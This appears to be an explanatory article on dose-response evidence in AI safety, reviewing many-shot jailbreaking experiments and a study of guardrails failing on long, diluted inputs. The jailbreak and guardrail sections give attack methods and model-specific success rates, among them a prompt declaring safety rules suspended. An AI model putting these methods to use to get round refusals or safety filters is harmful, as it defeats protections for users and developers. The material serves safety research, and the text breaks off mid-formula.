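# Dose-response curves as evidence in AI safety claims

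## What a dose-response curve is and when it shows a cause

A dose-response curve is a graph of how an outcome changes with the amount of something that may cause it. Pharmacologists and toxicologists use these curves to find out how much of a drug relieves a symptom or how much of a chemical does harm. Epidemiologists use them to argue that an exposure such as tobacco smoke causes a disease. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the argument, and often the name. They mostly study large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a given text and are then trained further to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. A typical experiment increases some quantity, such as the number of examples of bad behaviour in a model's input, and records how often the model fails. If failures rise step by step with the quantity,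 the researchers tend to conclude that the quantity causes them.

That conclusion is sometimes right, but a curve of the same shape can appear when the quantity has no effect, and the graph may not show the difference. Whether the conclusion holds depends largely on how the doses were determined.

### Doses, responses and their units

The *dose* is the quantity that researchers hypothesize causes the failure, and it is plotted on the horizontal axis. The *response* is the outcome they measure at each dose, usually a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. When the trials are harmful requests and a failure is a harmful answer instead of a refusal, the failure rate is called the *attack success rate*.

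Many doses are amounts of text, measured in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A token is about four characters of English, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), but how text is divided depends on the model's vocabulary. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives the example of "picture", which is one token, and "picnic", which is two ("pic" and "nic"). Prompts with the same content can also have very different token counts in different languages. The unit researchers use to count the dose, called the *dose measure*, can therefore change how a curve looks even when the experiment is the same.

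The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, so it limits any dose given in a prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) had a context window of 400,000 tokens, 272,000 of them for input (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). *You don't need long context* (2026) gives about 256,000 tokens (roughly a million characters of English) or more as typical of frontier models in late 2026.

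Other doses act on the model itself. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These stay fixed while people use the model, even when examples in a prompt steer its answers. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights through a further round of training on a smaller and more specific set of texts, so the effect of a dose of harmful training samples carries over into every later conversation.

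Experiments with thousands of answers usually use a second language model, the *judge model*, to score each answer as safe or unsafe, and its mistakes affect the curve. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers and misses 10% of unsafe ones. The measured failure rate will then stay between 3% and 90%, whatever the true rate is. If the judge also wrongly flags long answers more often than short ones, any dose that lengthens the answers will seem to make them more dangerous.

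### Hill's argument from the gradient

The best-known case for treating a graded relationship as evidence comes from *The Environment and Disease* (1965) by Austin Bradford Hill, a British medical statistician who had worked on smoking and lung cancer for more than fifteen years. Hill asked when an observer may conclude from an association between two things that one causes the other. He declined to define causation, but he thought the decisive question for preventive medicine was whether the harmful event would become more or less frequent if someone changed the suspected feature of the environment. He then set out nine viewpoints from which to examine an association, and the fifth was the "biological gradient, or dose-response curve".

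Hill's example was the yearly death rate from lung cancer among doctors. It was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. If we use the midpoint of each range, the rate was higher by about 0.07 per 1,000 for each extra daily cigarette in both of the first two steps. Hill thought this regular rise added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. If light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the causal hypothesis would have required a more complicated relationship between smoking and death. He advised investigators to always look for a gradient, but acknowledged that exposure is often hard to measure well.

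The gradient was strong evidence that cigarettes caused the deaths partly because no other plausible explanation fit it. Some other feature of smokers' lives might explain their deaths, but to explain the gradient it would have to vary with how much people smoked as well as whether they smoked. Hill argued, under another of his viewpoints, the strength of an association, that a feature so closely tied to the amount people smoke should be easy to detect, and nobody had detected one.

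Hill warned that none of the nine viewpoints could give indisputable evidence for or against a cause, and that none was a condition every real cause must meet. Later users often dropped this warning. Hill thought the viewpoints could help people judge whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". He added that tests of statistical significance cannot answer that question, since they deal only with chance.

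GRADE, the most widely adopted system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, nonetheless moves a body of non-randomised studies up a level if they show a dose-response gradient, on the ground that confounding is then less likely. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) dispute this in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, because a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the dose and the response, will produce a gradient by itself if it rises with the dose. In their example, overcrowding may lead people to drink and may also spread tuberculosis, in which case heavier drinking will go with more tuberculosis even if alcohol has no effect on the disease. Rothman and Greenland (2005) give an example from real data in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. Down syndrome becomes steadily more common with birth rank, from first-born children to later ones, because later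 children have older mothers and the risk rises with the mother's age, not with birth rank itself.

### A clean gradient with no effect behind it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the units of text in that reasoning are called *reasoning tokens*. Suppose a model gets 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard questions wrong, no matter how long it reasons, but it reasons longer on the hard ones. A researcher who doesn't know this sorts the answers into three buckets by the number of reasoning tokens.

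| Reasoning | Share of hard questions | Errors from easy questions | Errors from hard questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 4.5% | 4% | 8.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 2.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Long | 80% | 1% | 32% | 33% |

The error rate almost quadruples from the short bucket to the long one, but length causes none of the increase. Each bucket's error rate is 5% plus 35 percentage points times its share of hard questions, so the curve reflects difficulty. A larger sample would only narrow the margins of error around the same misleading numbers.

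If the researcher looked at easy and hard questions separately, the error rate would be the same at every length, 5% for easy questions and 40% for hard ones. This works only as well as the measure of difficulty. Suppose someone labels the questions and gets 80% of each kind right, regardless of length. Among the questions labeled "easy", hard ones make up about 3% of the short bucket, 20% of the medium one and 50% of the long one, so the error rates are 5.9%, 12% and 22.5%. The researcher has adjusted for difficulty and still sees a steep gradient. Epidemiologists call the confounding that remains after adjustment residual confounding.

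The other remedy is to set the length of the reasoning and give every length the same mix of questions. If the three buckets are equally large, about 47% of questions are hard, and the model would get about 21% of the questions wrong at every length.

Statisticians write the distinction with two kinds of average. Let *Y*(*t*) be the outcome that would occur at dose *t*, and *T* the dose that a question, model run or person actually receives. The causal dose-response curve is the average of *Y*(*t*) over everyone, E[*Y*(*t*)]. The graph of raw data shows the average outcome among those who happened to receive that dose, E[*Y* | *T* = *t*]. For long reasoning in the example the two are 21% and 33%. *Sufficient Causal Inference* (2026) lists what an analyst must assume in order to recover the causal curve from the raw data:

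- Consistency: the outcome observed at a dose is the outcome that this dose would produce.
- Positivity: every kind of case has some chance of receiving every dose. This fails if the model never reasons briefly on a hard question.
- Ignorability: among cases alike in their measured characteristics, the dose has no connection with how the case would have turned out at any given dose. The poor difficulty labels broke this one.

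### Assigned and self-selected doses

A dose is *assigned* when the experimenter sets it independently of the question, model run or person that receives it. It is *self-selected* when the model or user determines it, as with the length of a model's unprompted reasoning or the hours a person spends with a chatbot. Self-selected doses are prone to confounding, because whatever affects the dose may also affect the outcome.

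In a clear example from medicine, the dose was an inert pill. The Coronary Drug Project, a randomised trial of 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack, gave 2,787 of them a placebo. The men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than the men who took fewer. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites similar findings from other studies, including one that linked taking a placebo as prescribed to fewer road and workplace accidents. Nobody thinks the pills caused these differences. Men whose health is failing may stop taking pills, and people who are careful about taking them probably look after themselves in other ways too.

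The trial's analysts first reported the survival gap in 1980 and could not remove it by adjusting for many prognostic factors. Murray and Hernán (2018) describe in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* how later adjustment reduced it. They had records of 39 characteristics at the start of the trial and of most of these at visits every four months, so they could also adjust for changes in health that came before changes in pill-taking. The gap shrank to 2.5 points in their first re-analysis and to 0.01 points in the main analysis of 2018, though with a confidence interval from −12.2 to 13.2. Adjustment can evidently work, but here it took rich data and several decades of statistical development, and the analysts had the rare advantage of knowing that the right answer was close to zero.

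Random assignment removes the problem, because the people or questions at each dose then differ only by chance. Language-model researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can put the same question to the same model at every dose, which no doctor can do with a patient.

Researchers who set the dose themselves can easily lose that advantage if their analysis replaces it with something measured afterwards. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) disturbed a language model's internal computation and measured whether the model could detect it, with undisturbed sham runs for comparison. The researchers set the strength of each disturbance, but an earlier version of their statistical model related detection to the divergence that the disturbance caused. They went back to the strength they had set, because the divergence is a consequence of the treatment and depends on more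 than the dose. The same problem arises when someone assigns reasoning budgets to a model but plots its errors against the number of tokens it wrote, because the dose on the graph is then self-selected again.

### Bundled changes

Assignment does not rule out a *bundled change*, a second property that the experimenter alters along with the dose. Rothman and Greenland give the example of an investigator who believes that swamp gas causes malaria and drains the swamps in some districts but not others. Malaria falls in the drained districts, as the hypothesis predicts, but it falls because draining a swamp also removes its mosquitoes. Choosing the districts at random would not have exposed the mistake. Adding intermediate doses would not have exposed it either, since draining half of a swamp removes some of the gas and some of the mosquitoes.

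In experiments on language models, increasing the dose often changes ordinary features of the prompt too. A prompt with 100 examples of harmful behaviour is longer than a prompt with ten, puts more text between the system's original instructions and the question, and may cover a wider range of topics. Any of these differences, or the number of examples itself, could raise the failure rate. An experiment can separate them by holding one fixed while another varies, for instance by comparing the harmful prompt with a prompt of the same length that consists of harmless examples.

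### Shapes that rival explanations do not predict

Even when researchers control the dose imperfectly, they can use the shape of a curve to choose between explanations that predict different shapes. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute about women who took oestrogen after the menopause and had a much higher rate of endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb. One explanation was that oestrogen caused the cancer. The other was that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. The causal explanation predicted more cancer with longer use. The detection explanation predicted the most cancer among women who had only just started, since the bleeding tends to come early. The association turned out to be equally strong in short-term and long-term users, and Rothman and Greenland conclude that early detection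 could explain only a small fraction of the cases. Since the causal explanation had predicted an association that rose with longer use, the result is clearer evidence against the detection explanation than for the causal one.

A dose-response curve supports the claim that the dose caused the response if the experimenter assigned the dose, nothing else that matters changed with it, and rival explanations do not predict the curve's shape. A steady rise often does little to rule out rival explanations, because many confounders and other changes made along with the dose also produce steady rises.

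A cause also doesn't have to produce a *monotone* curve, meaning one that moves in only one direction, and several accepted causes don't. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors once prescribed in pregnancy, caused a vaginal cancer in some of the daughters, and the risk shows a single jump between no exposure and exposure. Rothman and Greenland suggest that every dose in use may have been large enough for the full effect. Alcohol gives a J-shaped curve, in which moderate drinkers die at a lower rate than non-drinkers and heavy drinkers die at the highest rate. Epidemiologists disagree about which parts of the J are causal. Some studies find only a rise, possibly because their categories of drinking are too broad to separate moderate drinkers from abstainers.

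*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (Höfler, 2005) explains why part of a dose-response curve can reflect a causal effect while another part reflects bias. A causal effect is a difference in outcome between two particular doses, so a curve with six doses contains five steps, each of which may have its own bias. The expected shape of the whole curve depends on a theory of the mechanism. For example, if extra reasoning first corrected a model's mistakes and later introduced new ones, the model's errors would fall and then rise, and reasoning would cause both changes. A curve that does not rise at every step therefore refutes only the causal hypotheses that predicted it would.

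### Flat ends and averages

Curves of failure rates can also flatten regardless of mechanism, because a rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%. *Saturation* is the flattening of a curve near such a floor or ceiling, where a further change in the dose barely changes the measured rate. For example, an attack might succeed 98% of the time at one dose and 99.5% of the time at a higher one. The line looks level on a graph because the rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points, but the odds (successes divided by failures) rise about fourfold, from 49 to 1 to 199 to 1. The share of requests that the model still refuses falls from one in 50 to one in 200. The same 1.5-point rise from 50% to 51.5% would raise the odds by only about 6%.

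At the floor, where few or no failures are recorded, the number of trials usually limits what a test can detect. A model that produces no failures in 300 trials may still have a failure rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Tests at low doses can therefore miss large effects. If a dose raised the true failure rate tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, a 300-trial test at each rate would record zero failures in both cases about 72% of the time.

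Averaging can mislead in the middle of the range as well. An *aggregate curve* is an average over many questions, requests or people, and its shape may match none of them. If ten questions each flip from a right answer to a wrong one at a different dose, the average error rate climbs in even steps of ten percentage points, although no single question responds gradually. Averaging over requests that differ in vulnerability has a similar effect. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) measured priming, the influence of earlier text on a model's later predictions, in nine groups of small language models. The average effect rose with the dose in all nine groups. In the smallest models, after the shortest training, the effect also rose monotonically for all 25 test items, but in the largest models, after the longest training, it did so for only 12 of the 25.

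The distinction matters when someone bases a safety rule on a straight line. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of interacting language models in 16 languages, related the proportion of alignment in a group to two indices of pathological behaviour. It found a monotone and roughly linear rise and concluded, "There is no safe dose." Its evidence against a threshold was a comparison between a straight line and a line with a bend at the median dose. Their scores on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters differed by less than two points for each index, too little to favour either line. There could still be a bend at another dose, or a different threshold in each language, since sixteen thresholds at different doses would average out to much the same line.

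## Number of example dialogues in a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will usually translate the next English word. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and each example a *shot*. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use in-context learning for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Each shot is an invented exchange in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant provides it. The attacker puts up to several hundred of these in one prompt and adds the real request at the end.

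The work came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The attack success rate rose with the number of examples for all four kinds of harmful request:

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
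| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The researchers assigned the number of examples and used the same final requests at every dose, so the difficulty of the requests cannot explain the rise. But prompt length increased along with the number of examples, reaching nearly 70,000 tokens.

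### How a smooth power law becomes a jump

Anil and colleagues also measured something finer than the attack success rate. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole answer. The researchers took harmful answers prepared in advance and computed the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave them. This number is zero for an answer that is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Its average over many requests followed a power law in the number of examples, *n*:

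−E[log P(harmful answer)] = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

*C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how fast the number falls, and *K* is the floor it approaches. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. This measure is useful because it changes even while harmful answers are too rare to appear in a sample.

Suppose that *C* is 40, *α* is 1 and *K* is zero, and that the harmful answer is "yes". Each doubling of the examples then halves the negative log-likelihood. Between 4 and 8 examples, it falls from 10 to 5, and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, a change that would be hard to notice in a hundred trials. Between 16 and 64 examples, it falls from 2.5 to 0.6, and the probability rises from 8% to 54%. If the model always gives its more likely answer, as many experimenters require for repeatability, it will answer "no" up to 57 examples and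 "yes" from 58 onwards. The attack success rate on that question then jumps from 0% to 100%, although the probability of "yes" rises gradually.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive a similar jump in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by treating each example as evidence about which character the model should play. In their account, the log odds of an in-character answer are *b* + *γN*^*β*, where *N* is the number of examples, *b* is the model's initial leaning, *γ* is the weight of the evidence, and *β* is below 1 because later examples add less than earlier ones. The odds are even at *N** = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/*β*). If *b* is −6, *γ* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, the probability of an in-character answer is 0.2% without examples, 5% with 9, 50% with 36 and 95% with 81.

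The tests of the formula used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, prompts with up to 128 examples, and three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and measured tipping points correlated at 0.97. The formula fits averages over many questions better than it fits individual answers, so it describes an aggregate curve.

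Log-likelihood is much less closely tied to attack success when the harmful answer is a paragraph. For the requests in the table, Anil and colleagues report negative log-likelihoods in the hundreds. A value of 400 means a probability of about one in 10^174, yet Claude 2.0 complied with many of these requests, because it could word a harmful answer in countless other ways. The power law for such requests describes how one particular wording becomes more likely, so it cannot by itself predict how often the model complies.

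### Evidence that models learn from the examples

Anil and colleagues suggest that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. They found power laws of the same form on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. Larger models, which tend to learn faster from examples, also adopted the harmful behaviour faster.

The power law is weak evidence for this. If every example has about *s* tokens, a prompt with *n* examples has *t* = *sn* tokens, and *C* × *n*^(−*α*) equals *Cs*^*α* × *t*^(−*α*). A power law in the number of examples is therefore also a power law in length, with the same exponent. Models also get better at predicting ordinary text with more preceding text, roughly as a power law. A researcher who thought only length mattered would therefore have expected the same line.

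Other results from the same study are harder to explain by prompt length. On final requests about deception, the attack failed when all the examples were about discrimination, but it worked about as well as with deception examples when the examples came from every category except deception. Prompts with the same number of examples should be similar in length, so the difference must come largely from the examples' content. The failure also suggests a limit on how far the effect of narrowly bad examples spreads, since many discriminatory answers did not make Claude 2.0 generally willing to do harm.

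In another test, adding a warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples reduced the attack success rate on deceptive requests from 61% to 2%, although it made the prompt slightly longer. Claude 2.0 could evidently still refuse at that length.

The personality questions give the clearest evidence of learning. In the collection that both teams used, "yes" fits the trait for half of the statements and "no" fits it for the other half, so a model that only became more agreeable in long prompts would match the trait about half of the time. All five models that Anil and colleagues tested matched the psychopathic answer almost every time after more than 128 examples. Bigelow and colleagues also found learning on a task in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings and only the examples revealed the new ones. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*,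 Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained models to suppress a behaviour and then brought it back with examples in the prompt. A formula that treats the examples as accumulating evidence accurately predicted when the behaviour would return.

In tests that use harmful requests, any compliant answer counts as a failure, so a model can fail without copying anything from the example dialogues. It only has to stop refusing, and a long prompt might cause that by itself.

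### Separating the number of examples from length

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length. They built three sets of harmful exchanges, each about 128,000 tokens long: 128 exchanges of about 1,000 tokens, 512 of about 250, and 2,048 of about 60. They tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 50 harmful requests that models had refused without examples. They ran each condition with five random orders of the examples and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. In the main runs, every prompt opened with a hostile instruction declaring the model's safety rules suspended.

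The two models with the largest effects gave these attack success rates:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 128 examples, 8,000 tokens | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| 128 examples, 32,000 tokens | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 128 examples, 128,000 tokens | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| 512 examples, 128,000 tokens | 86.6% | 84.8% |
| 2,048 examples, 128,000 tokens | 64.0% | 80.0% |

With the same number of examples, the Qwen model almost never failed when the prompt was short and almost always failed when it was longest. At the longest length, using sixteen times as many examples made the attack somewhat less successful. Kim and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on prompt length.

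The Llama model fits that conclusion only at the longest length. At 8,000 tokens, 128 short examples succeeded 68% of the time, 32 medium examples 2%, and 8 long ones 6%. Either the number of examples or their brevity must have mattered there. The experiment can't separate the two, because fitting more examples into the same total length means making them shorter.

The longest prompts had little effect on the other four models. With 512 harmful examples, the rates were 14% for Qwen2.5-14B, 4% for Qwen2.5-72B, and zero for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence for a sharp rise at 128,000 tokens comes mainly from two of the six models.

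The curves were not monotonic either. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 3% of requests with no examples in the prompt, 49% with two medium-sized examples, about 4% or fewer with 8 to 256, and 85% with 512. A single power law cannot describe such a curve, because a power law either only rises or only falls.

The hostile instruction seems to cause the early peak. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary request to be helpful, Llama-3.1-70B gave no harmful answers with up to 32 examples. Its rate of harmful answers was at most 6% with 64 to 256 examples and 78% with 512. Qwen2.5-7B also had no early peak, and its rate reached 92%. The late jump therefore does not depend on the hostile instruction. With that instruction, the rate may have fallen between the peak and the jump because the instruction stood at the top of the prompt and each added example put more text between it and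 the request, diluting its effect.

### Harmless and meaningless text as a placebo

Kim and colleagues also tried placebos. They filled the 128,000 tokens with other material and kept the hostile instruction:

| Content of the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 512 different harmful exchanges | 86.6% | 84.8% |
| 512 different harmless exchanges | 70.8% | 33.1% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 4.4% | 79.1% |
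| One harmless exchange, repeated | 8.4% | 84.5% |
| Exchanges made of dummy Latin | 10.0% | 76.0% |
| Continuous dummy Latin | 18.4% | 95.3% |
| Essays by Paul Graham | 67.6% | 14.7% |

At this length, a high rate did not require harmful examples, since each model exceeded 65% with material that contained none. Length alone did not guarantee a high rate either, because prompts of the same length produced rates from 4% to 87% in one model and from 15% to 95% in the other. The Qwen model failed most after varied, meaningful text, and the Llama model failed most after repetitive or meaningless text. If length weakened safety training in general, the two models would not be expected to show opposite patterns. Some of the rates are also imprecise. The Llama model's rate for the repeated harmful exchange had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points over five runs.

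Harmless exchanges are a poor control for length because they show an assistant that answers every question. With the hostile instruction in place, one harmless exchange raised the rate in Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%. The exchange was about 250 tokens, far too little text for length to explain the increase. The essays and the continuous dummy Latin contain no assistant, so they come closer to isolating the effect of length.

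In Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Kim and colleagues tested separately, the placebos had the opposite effect. The rate was about 14% without examples. It rose to 31% with 512 different harmful exchanges but fell to 3% with a repeated harmless exchange and to 1% with a repeated harmful one. Lengthening the prompt with repeated text made this model safer, and varied harmful examples more than offset that effect.

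Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, make a closer comparison, though only within 8,192 tokens. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long runs of harmful requests that an assistant had either answered or refused. After 28 to 48 answered requests, the model gave inappropriate answers to between 21% and 46% of new harmful requests, depending on the data set and the judge. After long runs of refusals, it never gave a truly inappropriate answer. At this length, the assistant's behavior in the examples clearly affected the model's answers. But a run of refusals probably encourages further refusals, so the comparison does not show how the model would have responded after neutral text.

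### Whether the studies conflict

Anil et al. and Kim et al. draw different conclusions, but their findings are mostly compatible because they come largely from different prompt lengths. If 205 examples took nearly 70,000 tokens, 32 examples took about 11,000, and by then Claude 2.0 was already complying with up to 18% of requests in a category. The late jump in the Qwen and Llama models came between roughly 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, almost entirely beyond the range of the earlier experiment. The cause of that jump is unlikely to explain a curve that began to rise at a sixth of the length. The jump may not be an effect of length itself, because 128,000 tokens was also the most that these models supported, and models may behave erratically near that limit.

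It is still unclear why harmful examples had so little effect at moderate prompt lengths on the models Kim and colleagues tested. Llama-3.1-8B is the best case to examine, because Ackerman and Panickssery jailbroke it with 48 examples or fewer, but Kim and colleagues recorded no harmful answers from it with 32 examples in a prompt of about the same length, even with a hostile instruction.

The markers that separate the speakers may account for much of this. Chat models learn to recognise special tokens that show where the user's turn ends and their own begins. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced these tokens with invented markers and kept everything else the same, the rate of inappropriate answers to harmful requests fell to between 0% and 1%. The prompt template in Kim's study labels the speakers with ordinary words. If the models received those labels as plain text, they may not have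 treated the examples as their own past behaviour. The markers may matter mainly in small models. When Anil and colleagues changed them for Claude 2.0, the exponent of the power law stayed about the same and the attack became, if anything, more effective.

Safety training had also changed between the studies. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models to resist many-shot prompts. Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after its training as an assistant. Harmful examples caused more failures than harmless ones before this training, as a learning account predicts, but fewer afterwards. Training may have taught the model to resist prompts with many recognisably harmful examples. The source of the examples could have strengthened this effect. Kim's team took theirs from public data sets, which developers may have used in safety training, while Anil's team had a model without safety training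 write new ones.

Further training can remove the effect of harmful examples and leave other in-context learning intact. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. Afterwards, at least 96% of the model's answers to the longest attacks were appropriate, and it did as well as before on a number puzzle that it could learn only from examples. Anil and colleagues had tried similar training, but it only increased the number of examples the attack needed, because the power law started from a safer level but kept its exponent.

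The two outcome measures can also give conflicting results. In Kim's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as examples were added, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero. Someone who saw only the first curve would conclude that the attack was working. The choice of measure does not by itself explain why the studies disagree, because Anil's team also counted harmful answers and found that they increased.

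### A design that would decide between the explanations

An experiment that varied the number of harmful examples and the total prompt length independently could show whether failures come from learning, from length weakening refusals, or both. For instance, it could put 0, 8, 32 or 128 examples of 250 tokens each in prompts of 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens, using the same examples at every length and filling the remaining space with essays. If models learn from the examples, failures should increase with the number of examples at each length. If length weakens refusals, failures should increase with length even without harmful examples. The experiment would also show whether adding examples increases failures more in longer prompts.

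The experiment would need a separate control for the position of the examples in the prompt. The filler separates the examples from the opening instruction if they come right before the request, and from the request if they come first, so the experimenter could use both arrangements. The prompts should have an ordinary opening instruction and the model's own speaker markers. A further set of prompts, with refusals in place of compliant answers, would test whether it matters if the examples show compliance or refusal.

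Such an experiment would also need more than 50 requests. With 50, a single request changes the failure rate by two percentage points, and shuffling the examples five times adds no new requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 30%, a researcher would need about 290 requests in each condition, or somewhat fewer if every condition used the same requests. All of these studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models with context windows of 256,000 tokens or more would allow a test at 128,000 tokens, well below their limit.

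## Length of the input and of the conversation

Researchers often report that language models become less safe as their context gets longer. Testing this requires adding text, and the placebo prompts in the many-shot experiments suggest that the content of that text may matter more than its length. Extra text also makes the harmful part a smaller share of the input and may move it further from the point where the model answers. In a conversation, the extra text includes the model's own earlier answers. Because these changes occur together, a curve that plots failures against length could reflect any of them.

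### Safety classifiers in long inputs

A *guardrail* is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, so that a company can block the unsafe ones. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took short passages with known labels from 17 public test sets and surrounded each with neutral text from Wikipedia. The total length ran from 256 to 32,768 words, which is more than 40,000 tokens. They tested 13 guardrails, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, which gave 15 sets of results. On average, detection of unsafe passages fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest inputs, while recognition of safe passages changed by only 1.3 points. Six of the 15 show how much the guardrails differed:

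| Guardrail | Unsafe detected, 256 words | Unsafe detected, 4,096 words | Unsafe detected, 32,768 words | Safe recognised, 256 words | Safe recognised, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B (strict) | 84.6% | 68.7% | 18.4% | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
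| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |

The average change for safe passages is small because large changes, ranging from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 17, cancel out. In 11 of the 15 sets of results, recognition of safe passages improved with length, but only because the guardrail labelled more passages of both kinds safe. In the most extreme case, ShieldGemma labelled all the longest inputs safe, so it scored 100% on safe passages without distinguishing them from unsafe ones.

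The other four guardrails often produced output that was neither label, for up to 40% of the longest inputs. Chen and colleagues counted all such output as wrong, which lowers both rates. Part of the measured fall in detection is therefore a failure to answer in the required format. The average also does not show that NemotronGuardV2's curve is not monotone. It detected more unsafe passages at 32,768 words than at 4,096.

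### Dilution and absolute length

An unsafe passage of 100 words makes up 39% of a 256-word input but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. Chen and colleagues call this shrinking share "dilution". To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, they built a second set of inputs in which the unsafe passage repeats until it fills the whole input, so the share of unsafe text stays at 100% as the length grows.

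| Material around the unsafe passage | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |
| Gap | 9.4 points | 42.4 points | |

The gap between the two rates widened by 33 points, from 9.4. If length alone caused the failures, both rates would have fallen by about the same amount. The widening accounts for about two-thirds of the fall with neutral text. The remaining 18 points of that fall occurred without any dilution, so length seems to have some effect of its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that some inputs may have exceeded what the guardrails could process, or put text at positions that were rare in the guardrails' training data.

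The split is only approximate because repeating a passage also changes several things at once. A 100-word passage appears more than 300 times in the longest input, including near the beginning and the end, so a guardrail has many chances to detect it. That could offset some of the harm from length, making 18 points too low. But such repetitive text is unusual and may itself disrupt a model, which would make 18 points too high. A cleaner control would lengthen the input with different unsafe passages and neutral text while keeping the unsafe share fixed at, for example, 10%.

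A further experiment supports dilution without relying on repetition. The researchers hid parts of inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words from six guardrails. The guardrails labelled 47.8% of the unsafe inputs unsafe with the full text visible, 70.2% with only the unsafe passage visible, and 24.0% with only an equally long piece of filler visible. Shortening the visible text therefore helped only when the unsafe passage remained. The 24.0% must be false alarms, because no unsafe text was visible, so some of the 47.8% may also be luck rather than detection.

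One remedy is to cut a long input into short pieces and check each separately, so that an unsafe passage makes up a larger share of the text being checked. This raised detection considerably, but it is weaker evidence for dilution than it seems, because a guardrail that blocks the whole input when it flags any piece has more chances to flag both safe and unsafe inputs as the number of pieces grows. With 64-word pieces, the guardrails wrongly flagged 22% of safe inputs at 256 words (four pieces) and 75% at 32,768 words (512 pieces).

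### When neutral text does harm

Language models combine information from different parts of an input through *attention*. At each step, the model gives every token in view a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If the relevant token has the score *s* and the others have scores *s*ⱼ, the weight on the relevant token is

*a* = e^*s* / (e^*s* + Σ e^*s*ⱼ)

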